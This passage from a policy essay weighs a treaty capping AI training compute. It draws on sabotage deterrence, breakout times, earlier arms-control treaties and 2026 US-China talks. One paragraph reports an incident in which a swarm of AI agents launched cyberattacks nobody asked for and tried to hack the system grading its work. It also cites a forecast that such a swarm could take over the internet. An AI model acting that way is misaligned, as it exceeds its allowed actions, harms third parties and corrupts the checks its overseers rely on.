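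This is persuasive only if the danger is as great and as near as they believe, and if the attacker has its facts right. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist, and a data centre's purpose is harder to see from outside than a missile's. A promise not to retaliate would also do little to restrain a nuclear-armed country under attack, and a non-member wouldn't have made one. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) adds that it is unclear how much a strike on AI infrastructure would escalate a conflict, or whether AI companies and scientists would be lawful targets in a war.

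Leaving force out of the treaty wouldn't remove the danger, though. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that if one country seemed about to gain a decisive advantage from AI, its adversaries might accept a risk of nuclear war to prevent it.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) try to turn that danger into a source of stability. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If either superpower made a bid for AI dominance, the other would sabotage the project, first covertly, then with open cyberattacks and, if those failed, with missiles or bombs. Neither would try, because each would expect this response. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, so the practical task is to make the threats stabilising.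 *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that mutual deterrence has an advantage over racing because it slows both sides.

A simple calculation shows what the threat has to achieve. Suppose a state would gain G if its project succeeded and lose L if rivals stopped it, and let s be the chance that they notice in time and succeed in stopping it. The attempt is a bad bet only if

s × L > (1 − s) × G, or s > G ÷ (G + L)

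In nuclear deterrence, an attacker risks the destruction of its own cities, so even a small chance of retaliation is enough to deter it. Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a state that pursues AI dominance might lose only a few data centres. If it values success ten times as much as what it stands to lose, its rivals need a better than 91% chance of stopping it to deter the attempt.

Critics of MAIM mostly doubt that s could be so high. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) contends that rivals cannot reliably see each other's progress. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists further differences from nuclear weapons, including unclear red lines and the difficulty of proving who carried out an attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* also questions whether sabotage can deny progress for long. A strike destroys chips, but researchers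 keep their knowledge and probably a copy of the model. *Against racing to AGI* notes that if developers learned to protect their projects from hackers, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes alone, which would be dangerously unstable.

Governments may also refuse to stay vulnerable. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States threaten sanctions and other consequences against anyone who sabotages American AI, although MAIM depends on each side remaining open to sabotage by the other. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes mutual threats of sabotage as a possible default whose stability is uncertain.

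An accord would remedy some of these weaknesses. A compute cap gives both sides the same red line, inspections show whether anyone is approaching it, and chips gathered at known sites are easier to disable. An accord would therefore make the threat of sabotage more credible, though each member would also be giving its rival a list of targets.

### Withdrawal and breakout time

A state can also leave lawfully, as most treaties allow, and resume development with the chips it kept. Arms control specialists call the time it would then need to reach the forbidden goal its "breakout time," and the other members have only that long to notice and respond.

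Training time gives a rough lower estimate of the breakout time. A million H100s would need 29 days to train a model that takes 10^27 FLOP. To keep the breakout time above a year, the state would have to own fewer than about 80,000 H100s, or about 13,000 after a year in which algorithms became six times more efficient. Broadcom shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in one quarter of 2026. Superintelligence might take far more compute, or many experiments before the final run, so the breakout time could be much longer. But no country with a large AI industry could get near a safe figure by giving up only a few of its chips.

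A state that leaves the accord can train a model on chips that had been serving customers, or on switched-off chips once someone connects them. If the accord checked only what running chips were doing, a member could build up a reserve of idle ones without breaking any rule. The MIRI draft therefore counts broken, surplus and retired chips as working ones until officials certify their destruction. Inspectors must keep verifying that switched-off chips stay off, and the Council may limit annual production to replacements and modest growth.

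The draft requires a departing state to give 12 months' notice. In that time a million H100s could complete a dozen runs of 10^27 FLOP, so notice is useful only if monitoring continues. Before it leaves, the state must also hand over or disable every cluster above 16 H100s, along with its advanced chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues found no real precedent for such a requirement. It might work on a small country, but a superpower that had decided its supreme interests were at stake would be very unlikely to dismantle its own data centres to comply. If a state refuses, the draft again relies on the threat of force.

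Other arrangements would work without the departing state's cooperation. The United States and China could each hold a switch that permanently disables the other's chips. New chips could need licences, renewed regularly by several governments, to keep running. Members could also place their most important data centres in third countries that would seize them if the owner left. The safest method would be to destroy existing chips and the factories that make them, since a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues reject this because it would sacrifice everything people now do with AI. Disabling switches would preserve those uses, but a rival could threaten to use them in an unrelated trade dispute, and a hacker who gained control of one could shut down much of a country's economy. Licences that expire after a few weeks are less drastic, because a government whose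 rival refused to renew them would have time to negotiate before its chips stopped.

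## What do earlier treaties on dangerous technologies show?

Over the past century, states have tried most of the measures in the AI drafts, including numerical caps, control of a scarce input, inspection of private companies and limits on trade with non-member states. Five treaties provide the main evidence.

| Treaty | What it counts | How members check | What a cheat gains | What outsiders face | Result |
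|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Tons of warship | Exchange of ship data | A somewhat stronger ship | No oversized warships from members' yards | Ended the battleship race, started a cruiser race, expired in 1936 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Kilograms of nuclear material | Inspectors, seals and cameras | A nuclear weapon | Export controls | Nine nuclear-armed states, fewer than many feared |
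| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Nothing | No inspections | A weapon that rivals have given up | No trade penalty | A vast secret Soviet programme |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Tonnes of chemicals, weighted by harm to the ozone layer | National reports and air samples | Cheaper production | A trade ban | Almost complete phase-out |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Tonnes of listed chemicals | Inspection of stockpiles and commercial plants | A weapon of limited use against a prepared army | Limits on trade in listed chemicals | Destruction of all declared stockpiles, but some later attacks |

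### Counting warships by the ton

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning battleships that they could hardly afford. In February 1922 they signed a treaty with France and Italy that capped the total weight of each navy's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), then the main measure of military power. The treaty allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each (Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922). No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and with a few exceptions none of the five countries could start building one for ten years.

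The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty defined a ship's weight as its weight when ready for sea, with its crew, ammunition and stores but without fuel. A compute rule similarly has to specify which operations count. Members told each other the dimensions and building dates of their replacement ships, but nobody inspected them. Hiding an extra battleship was hardly possible because each took years to build in a large shipyard, but a navy could understate a ship's weight. In the 1930s Japan declared its Mogami-class cruisers at 8,500 tons, well below their true weight.

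The Washington Naval Treaty's cap on battleships held. Arms Control Wonk (2012) puts the existing and planned capital ships that the United States gave up at 771,000 tons, which is more than it kept. But the treaty allowed any number of smaller warships of up to 10,000 tons with guns of up to 8 inches, and navies began building ships right up to those limits. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Treaty Cruisers* (1931) credited the conference with creating this type of ship. *Five Arms Control Lessons* (Costlow, 2022) quotes the historian Sadao Asada's finding that the Japanese navy intended its heavy cruisers as "substitutes" for battleships.

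The members tried and failed to cap cruisers at Geneva in 1927. Hall (1982), in an Oxford thesis on the treaty system, places the low point of relations between Britain and the United States just after that failure, so the dispute was bitter even between friendly states. The members did not agree on cruiser limits until they met in London in 1930, eight years after the first treaty.

The treaty also let members convert some capital ships into aircraft carriers instead of scrapping them. Japan converted the Akagi and the Kaga, and both launched planes against Pearl Harbor in 1941. A cap on training compute would similarly push developers towards methods it didn't count, such as distillation and longer reasoning.

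Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934 that it would end the Washington Naval Treaty, and it faced no penalty for doing so. The treaty ended for all five members two years later. Cordell Hull, the American secretary of state, expressed regret in a *Press Release Issued by the Department of State* (1934) but acknowledged that any nation had the right not to renew.

Costlow argues that the treaty made the US Congress hesitate to pay for ships that a later agreement might scrap, so the American navy stayed below its limits while Japan built, and by 1941 Japanese planners saw a reason to strike before the Americans caught up. But the treaty allowed the United States to build more, so this is mainly a criticism of how Congress used it. According to a U.S. Naval Institute history, historians broadly agree that the system improved international relations and cut military spending, though it never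 ended the rivalry between navies. It gave taxpayers more than a decade of relief. The two-year notice period was long enough for rivals to start building ships, whereas a state leaving a compute accord could finish a forbidden training run in weeks.

### Counting nuclear material by the kilogram

A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are difficult to make. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, relies on this difficulty. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and agree to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keep account of their nuclear material. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to negotiate disarmament.

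The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of material from which somebody might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* gives the current values. For plutonium, the figure is 8 kilograms. For highly enriched uranium, it is 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235, and for less enriched uranium 75 kilograms, because a bomb-maker would still have to enrich it and would lose some on the way. Reactor fuel is about 4% uranium-235, so a significant quantity of it weighs

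75 ÷ 0.04 = 1,875 kilograms

The other number is the detection time, which the IAEA defines as the longest time that may pass between someone diverting the material and inspectors finding out. The goal is about one month for material ready for use in a bomb, three months for plutonium still inside spent fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group proposed the original values in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning, not as requirements.

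A compute accord could use the same pair of numbers. Its significant quantity would be the number of hidden chips that could reach the cap within the detection time:

chips = cap ÷ (operations per chip per second × detection time)

An H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or about 10^21 in a month (2.6 × 10^6 seconds). Reaching a cap of 10^24 FLOP in a month would therefore take about 1,000 chips, and reaching a cap of 10^26 would take about 100,000. Inspectors would probably miss a well-hidden site with 1,000 chips but have a fair chance of finding one with 100,000.

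South Africa was a success for the IAEA. It built six nuclear bombs in secret, dismantled them and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Inspectors went through the operating records of its enrichment plant, worked out how much weapons-grade uranium the plant could have produced and compared this with what the government declared. They found no sign that any was missing. But South Africa wanted the inspectors to succeed and opened its sites and records to them.

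North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and declared in 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. Inspectors' samples showed that it had separated plutonium several times, so it probably had more than it declared. North Korea refused the inspectors access to two waste sites, froze its nuclear programme in 1994 under a deal with the United States, expelled the inspectors in 2002 and left the treaty in 2003. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Inspectors had detected the false declaration fourteen years earlier, but other governments could not agree on anything that would stop the programme.

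Inspectors missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme before the Gulf War of 1991 because they visited only the sites that Iraq had declared. The IAEA responded with an additional protocol that gives it more information and access. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that 137 of the states with full safeguards had this protocol in force in 2024. The IAEA could conclude for only 75 of them that all nuclear material was in peaceful use. For 61 others, it could confirm this only for the material they had declared. Ruling out hidden activity is slow even with an established inspectorate and a physical substance to look for.

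In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but today nine have them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) counts export controls, intelligence and the American promise to defend allies as parts of the same system. That system is now under strain. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that the treaty's 2026 review conference ended without consensus and that American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities have not ended its programme.

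### Inspectors in chemical plants

Many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses. Factories use phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War, to make plastics. They also use thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas, to make inks and dyes. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, therefore had to cover private industry, and its drafters sorted chemicals into schedules with different thresholds.

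Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state may hold no more than one tonne in total of the most dangerous chemicals, such as sarin, and only for research, medicine or protection against such chemicals. A plant that handles more than one tonne of thiodiglycol a year must declare it, and one that handles more than ten tonnes can be inspected. For phosgene, the thresholds are 30 and 200 tonnes. The MIRI draft has a similar structure, in that it leaves small training runs alone, supervises medium ones and bans large ones.

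Before the Covid pandemic, inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention visited about 240 industrial sites a year. Visits last one to four days, and companies can insist that confidential papers stay on site. The main American chemical trade association supported the treaty and helped design the procedures. It had a commercial motive, because countries in the treaty must restrict trade in listed chemicals with countries outside it, and American companies would have lost sales if the United States had not joined. AI companies might support a treaty for the same reason if joining were the only way to reach foreign customers or chips. But they could have more to lose from inspections, which might expose their most valuable product, than a chemical company does by showing that it isn't making sarin.

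By July 2023, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all 72,304 tonnes of their declared chemical weapons. The record on undeclared weapons is worse. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The treaty's own investigators later found that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin in 2017. Members could have demanded a challenge inspection at short notice, a tool the MIRI draft also relies on, but none has ever done so. Routine inspections continue because they involve no accusation, but governments seem much less willing to request an inspection that amounts to a public one. A compute accord would therefore be safer if it relied mainly on routine visits.

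### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. It sets no numerical limits and has no inspection body. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union was one of the three sponsors of the Biological Weapons Convention. At about the time it ratified the treaty, it founded Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that posed as a civilian drug enterprise and developed weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which the government blamed on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only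 in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

The Soviet Union, which controlled its citizens' travel and communications, kept its biological weapons programme mostly hidden for about fifteen years, despite a very large staff and a fatal accident. Whistleblowers might not expose a secret AI project either, especially since it could be much smaller. The Soviet case also shows that a state can gain an advantage by cheating when its rivals comply, since the United States had already destroyed its own biological weapons.

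Members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated an inspection system from 1995 to 2001. The United States then rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of its biotechnology companies. A laboratory can grow a dangerous quantity of bacteria from a tiny sample in ordinary equipment, so inspectors have little to count. Software is similarly hard to inspect, but training a large model still takes thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can count.

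### Ozone, trade and substitutes

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, useful chemicals in refrigerators, foams and spray cans, and they destroyed the ozone layer that shields life from ultraviolet light. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, states first agreed to halve their use by about 1999. They later tightened the schedule, so that rich countries stopped by 1996 and poorer ones by 2010. The protocol defines a country's consumption as

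production + imports − exports

and multiplies each chemical's tonnage by the damage that it does. A tonne of CFC-115, for example, counts as 0.6 tonnes of CFC-11. A compute cap has no such weighting, since an operation in an old training method counts as much as one in a method six times better.

Members of the Montreal Protocol stopped buying CFCs from outsiders and later stopped selling to them. A country that stayed out would have lost most of its suppliers and customers. Poorer members got ten extra years and a fund, now worth more than $4 billion in total, that paid for new equipment. Every UN member eventually joined. Under the MIRI draft, outsiders would also risk losing supplies, but poorer states would get less in return for joining.

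Substitutes were essential to the international limits on CFCs. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, backed limits in 1986 and could expect to sell the replacements, while households kept their refrigerators. A country that gives up stronger general-purpose AI has no comparable substitute, although specialised models might replace part of the benefit.

The protocol also has a fast way to adjust its limits. If members can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority that includes most rich and most poor members can tighten the schedule for a listed chemical, and the change binds everyone after six months without a new round of ratification. A compute accord would need a process at least as quick. Scholefield and colleagues cite Heim and Koessler's view that thresholds may need revision every couple of months. Neither the United States nor China is likely to let other countries outvote it on so important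 a limit.

Cheating on the Montreal Protocol was rare but did happen. In 2018 American government scientists reported that annual emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 13,000 tonnes since 2012, although reported production was close to zero. Other researchers traced around half of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell. The American scientists could detect the increase without any country's permission because the gas spreads through the whole atmosphere, but a secret AI training run leaves no trace that can be measured this way.

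### How AI differs

The most obvious difference between frontier AI and the technologies covered by earlier treaties is commercial value. Battleships and sarin had no civilian market, and CFCs had replacements. Frontier models are the main product of some of the world's most valuable companies. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) puts the annual revenue of TSMC, one firm in the AI supply chain, at $165 billion.

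The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) concludes that treating AI as a weapon that states can count and cap is a "category error", because AI is a general-purpose capability and the real competition is over chips, factories and talent. The papers in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) also find traditional arms control unsuitable. But inspectors already supervise two large civilian industries, nuclear power and chemicals. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) considers limits on AI feasible in some cases and names restrictions on hardware as one possible method. AI's general usefulness means that limits would restrict good uses along with bad ones, but it doesn't prevent states from counting chips.

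The falling amount of compute needed for a given AI capability is a harder problem. The IAEA has used 8 kilograms of plutonium as its significant quantity since the 1970s. Critics have argued that a skilled bomb-maker needs much less, but physics sets a minimum that changes little from year to year. If the plutonium requirement fell as fast as the compute requirement, to a sixth each year, it would drop from 8 kilograms to 37 grams in three years, and inspectors would have to track quantities that small.

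Stolen plutonium also stays scarce. A thief with 8 kilograms can make one bomb and must then find more, whereas someone who steals a model's parameters can make any number of copies and run them wherever there are enough chips. Copying also makes disarmament harder to prove. Inspectors could weigh South Africa's uranium, but a government that deleted a forbidden model in front of them could have another copy hidden elsewhere.

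Negotiators of a compute agreement would have an advantage that most earlier negotiators lacked, because the key factories have few owners. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips, whereas many countries mine uranium or make basic chemicals. Chips also wear out or become obsolete within a few years, while plutonium lasts for thousands of years.

Algorithmic progress can easily outweigh that decay. Suppose half of a hidden stock of chips fails within three years, while training becomes six times more efficient each year, or 216 times over the whole period. If the project can obtain the new methods, the remaining chips can do 108 times as much as the full stock could at the start. Controlling the factories would therefore be most valuable early on, or alongside measures that slow research.

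Anthropic says in a June report, which Goldstein quotes, that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that earlier verification systems took decades to build. The cruder methods would take much less time, but building trust between the parties might still take decades.

### Does arms control need equals?

A common argument against an AI treaty with China is that arms control has only ever worked between equals. Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist on arms control with Russia, made the most careful version of this argument in *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in September 2026. He limits his claim to bilateral agreements on strategic weapons, which he says have worked only when the parties were roughly equal overall or when one of them had concluded that it couldn't win.

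Most of the Cold War treaties fit this pattern. SALT II in 1979, START in 1991 and New START in 2010 set identical limits on missiles and bombers. SALT I in 1972 froze a Soviet lead in missiles but did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, where the United States was ahead. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States only 846, but by then Mikhail Gorbachev had decided that his country could not afford the arms race.

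The Washington treaty had five members, so it falls outside the claim, but Japan's reasoning matches McGuire's second situation. Its navy wanted 70% of the American tonnage. In a message Costlow quotes, naval leaders in Tokyo accepted less because it was "obvious that the Empire cannot compete with the United States numerically". Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō saw the unequal ratio as an advantage because it also limited the United States, which could have built far more.

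Britain fits the theory less well. It came to Washington with a larger fleet than the United States and still agreed to come down to equality. The treaty's lists of ships to keep initially gave Britain 580,450 tons and the United States 500,650. McGuire could reply that Britain, too, knew it would lose a race. That is probably true, but it shows that present strength matters less than what each side expects to happen without a treaty. A country may sign because it expects to lose its lead or, if it is already behind, to fall further behind.

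The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, is another difficult case. McGuire counts it as a treaty between equals because both sides had already tested a great deal. But they reached an agreement even though the United States then had about 28,000 warheads and the Soviet Union about 4,000. Both countries could still test underground, and the Soviet Union later caught up, so the treaty doesn't contradict McGuire's narrower claim that no country still hoping to win has let a treaty stop it from catching up. China would have to accept such a restriction under a strict compute cap.

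The Non-Proliferation Treaty is openly unequal, since it lets five members keep nuclear weapons and forbids all the others to have them. Some of the others gave up serious options, including Sweden, which had worked towards a bomb for years. McGuire considers only bilateral treaties and so leaves this one out, with some reason, because Sweden was not competing with the United States for leadership. But the treaty has lasted more than half a century, so an unequal bargain can endure if the weaker parties get something they value, such as protection or technology.

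McGuire's rule also rests on few cases, most of them between the same two countries. It is easy to say afterwards that any weaker state that signed must have given up. The leaders' own words support that reading for Japan and the Soviet Union, but without such evidence, this exception could be used to explain away almost any treaty. Gottemoeller (2025), who negotiated New START for the United States, told the Senate that new talks could restrain China's "rush to parity" in nuclear weapons and called this aim "doable". That would be a clear counterexample to the rule, but it hasn't happened so far, and New START expired in February 2026 without a successor.

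The unequal ratios seem to have damaged the naval system more after the signing than before it. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada, 1993) describes strong and growing opposition on Japan's Naval General Staff. In 1930 Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi accepted a compromise that gave Japan almost 70% of American strength in smaller warships but little more than 60% in heavy cruisers. A gunman shot him soon afterwards, and he died of his wounds. In the note that accompanied Japan's withdrawal, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Hirosi Saito said his government wanted "the discontinuance of the ratio system". The Americans and British refused Japan equality, and Japan's delegates walked out of the last conference on 15 January 1936. By then Japan had also invaded Manchuria and left the League of Nations, so equal tonnage might not have saved the treaty.

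A compute agreement could avoid a ratio by setting the same cap on training runs for everyone. But an equal cap would let China catch up with the United States, and McGuire finds no precedent for a leader giving up its advantage this way. A limit on each country's total stock of chips could preserve the American lead, but only if the treaty set the kind of ratio that Japan came to reject.

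## Would the United States, China and others agree?

A government deciding whether to limit its AI developers risks falling behind a rival if it does, and helping drive a race that ends badly for everyone if it doesn't. A simple model from game theory shows why the kind of bargain governments can reach depends on which risk seems larger.

### Two versions of the race

Suppose the United States and China can each restrain their developers or let them race. If both restrain them, each country scores 0. If only one country lets its developers race, it gains a lead worth 10 points and the other loses 10. In a catastrophe, each would lose 100. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning doesn't depend on their exact size.

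Start with a low danger: a 4% chance of catastrophe if one country races and 6% if both do. A country that races alone scores 10 − (0.04 × 100) = 6, and the one that held back scores −10 − 4 = −14. If both race, neither gains a lead and each scores −6. The American score comes first in each cell:

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 0, 0 | −14, 6 |
| **United States races** | 6, −14 | −6, −6 |

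This is a prisoner's dilemma. The United States and China each score more by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and score −6, although both would prefer 0.

If the chances of catastrophe are 20% and 25% instead, the scores become:

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 0, 0 | −30, −10 |
| **United States races** | −10, −30 | −25, −25 |

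Racing alone is now worse than mutual restraint, because the added danger outweighs the lead. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each country wants to restrain if the other will, but would still rather race than be the only one holding back. With these scores, a government does better to restrain if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. The prisoner's dilemma turns into an assurance game when the danger from racing alone reaches 10%, because at that point the danger cancels the value of the lead.

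Verification gives each side grounds for trust in the assurance game and makes cheating less rewarding in the prisoner's dilemma. If inspectors expose cheating in time for the other country to race too, the cheater scores −6 instead of 6. By the same formula as for threats of sabotage, cheating loses points on average once the chance of exposure exceeds 6 ÷ (6 + 6), or 50%. If the lead were worth 50 points instead of 10, the chance of exposure would have to exceed 88%.

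The two governments also need similar beliefs about the danger. If the United States put the danger at the lower level and China put it at the higher one, then without inspections the United States would race whatever China did, and China, expecting this, would race too. Their leaders do talk about the danger differently. According to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi Jinping has said that AI must develop under human control.

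### The calls for a slowdown

The United States and China agreed to discuss AI before most of the industry's appeals. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi agreed to an official dialogue during Trump's visit to Beijing in May. In June Anthropic called for a mechanism that would let rivals verify a pause. Its chief executive published an essay the same month, and The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* noted that the company wanted binding audits while portraying AI as a strategic weapon of states. In July more than 1,300 employees of AI companies issued an open letter.

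The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident made it harder to dismiss loss of control as hypothetical. A swarm of OpenAI's agents launched cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, on targets unrelated to their task. By Amodei's account, agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the swarm tried to hack the system that was grading its work. The attacks hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei wrote that milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. That forecast depends on Amodei's expectation of very fast progress.

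Amodei published the essay with this warning, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September. It came a few days after an Anthropic researcher had publicly resigned over the dangers of AI. The essay proposes three steps:

- Frontier companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
- Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes coordination difficult.
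- The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes how Amodei ranked possible global agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Getting rivals to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. Amodei argued that such a limit would sacrifice little strategic advantage, and compared it to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side able to deter the other. The comparison understates the difficulty of verification, since satellites could count missile silos but cannot measure how fast AI is improving itself.

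Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day that the industry needed to slow down, and promised outside evaluators similar access. Elon Musk, whose company rents data centre capacity to Anthropic, wrote "Dario is right" (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, also endorsed the essay. These endorsements required little sacrifice, though OpenAI had already said in August that it would slow work on its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns.

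### What the governments did

Trump played down the idea on 13 September. Castillo and Chan (2026), in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, quote him as saying that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". A president who believes this values the lead very highly, which makes cheating hardest to deter.

Xi visited Washington later that month. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. But the two countries set up a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The warning channel could stop one country from mistaking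 a runaway swarm for a deliberate attack, but it doesn't limit either country's AI development. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX and the president of OpenAI. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* gives its formal title as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies promised outside audits, strong internal controls and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump planned to appoint about ten people to oversee the accord.

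The accord has no penalties, so a company that breaks its promises risks embarrassment but no fine. Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). Rivals have a motive to expose each other's failures, but they also share an interest in lenient standards. The accord's text suggests that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", as quoted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

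In November the US administration sought both to cooperate and to compete with China on AI. On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Six days later the Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres.

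Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that both leaders want a human involved in any major military operation. The official Chinese report, Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), gives Xi's broader position that the two countries should prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control at all times. In 2024, President Biden and Xi had made a narrower statement about nuclear weapons. As Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out, neither government has explained how the new understanding will work. The understanding concerns how armed forces use AI, so even a strict version would not restrict training. The leaders are due to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit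 in Miami.

### What Beijing wants

Chinese officials say they want to cooperate on AI risks, but they object to terms that preserve an American lead. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei's essay asked Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and chip-making equipment and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance.

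Two weeks later Guo said that China was willing to keep talking to the United States, but that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) also reports that he called for a "fair and equitable" system. Giving the United Nations the main role fits poorly with MIRI's draft, in which the United States and China alone run the executive council, but is more consistent with China's efforts to win support from developing countries. At a summit in New Delhi in September, Xi promoted a Chinese-led network for open-source AI, Hsiao reported. None of these statements endorses a limit on training compute.

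China would probably want looser chip controls in return for such a limit. According to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, the two countries' trade negotiators now coordinate most of the AI talks, which are likely to cover export controls. An agreement could in principle let China buy more chips if they went into monitored sites open to inspection. But access to chips may be a weaker incentive than Washington assumes. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200s they were allowed to buy, because China is trying to develop its own chips.

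The two sides also disagree about who is winning. Bessent thinks China's chip industry is probably many years behind. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators think Washington sought talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. If McGuire is right that a weaker state accepts limits only once it concludes that it can't win, neither government is close to accepting them.

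### Four American positions

Supporters of an immediate halt by treaty, such as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, have the simplest answer to the prisoner's dilemma, which is that neither country gains by winning the race. If nobody can control a superintelligence, the country that builds one first dies with everyone else, so the American and Chinese governments should both want to stop as soon as they understand this. They wouldn't need to trust each other if inspections worked. The argument fails if leaders don't share the premise, and Trump clearly doesn't. Supporters can reply that beliefs sometimes change quickly, and that a treaty text and inspection tools take time to prepare. There is a strong case for preparing them even for someone who thinks a halt is premature.

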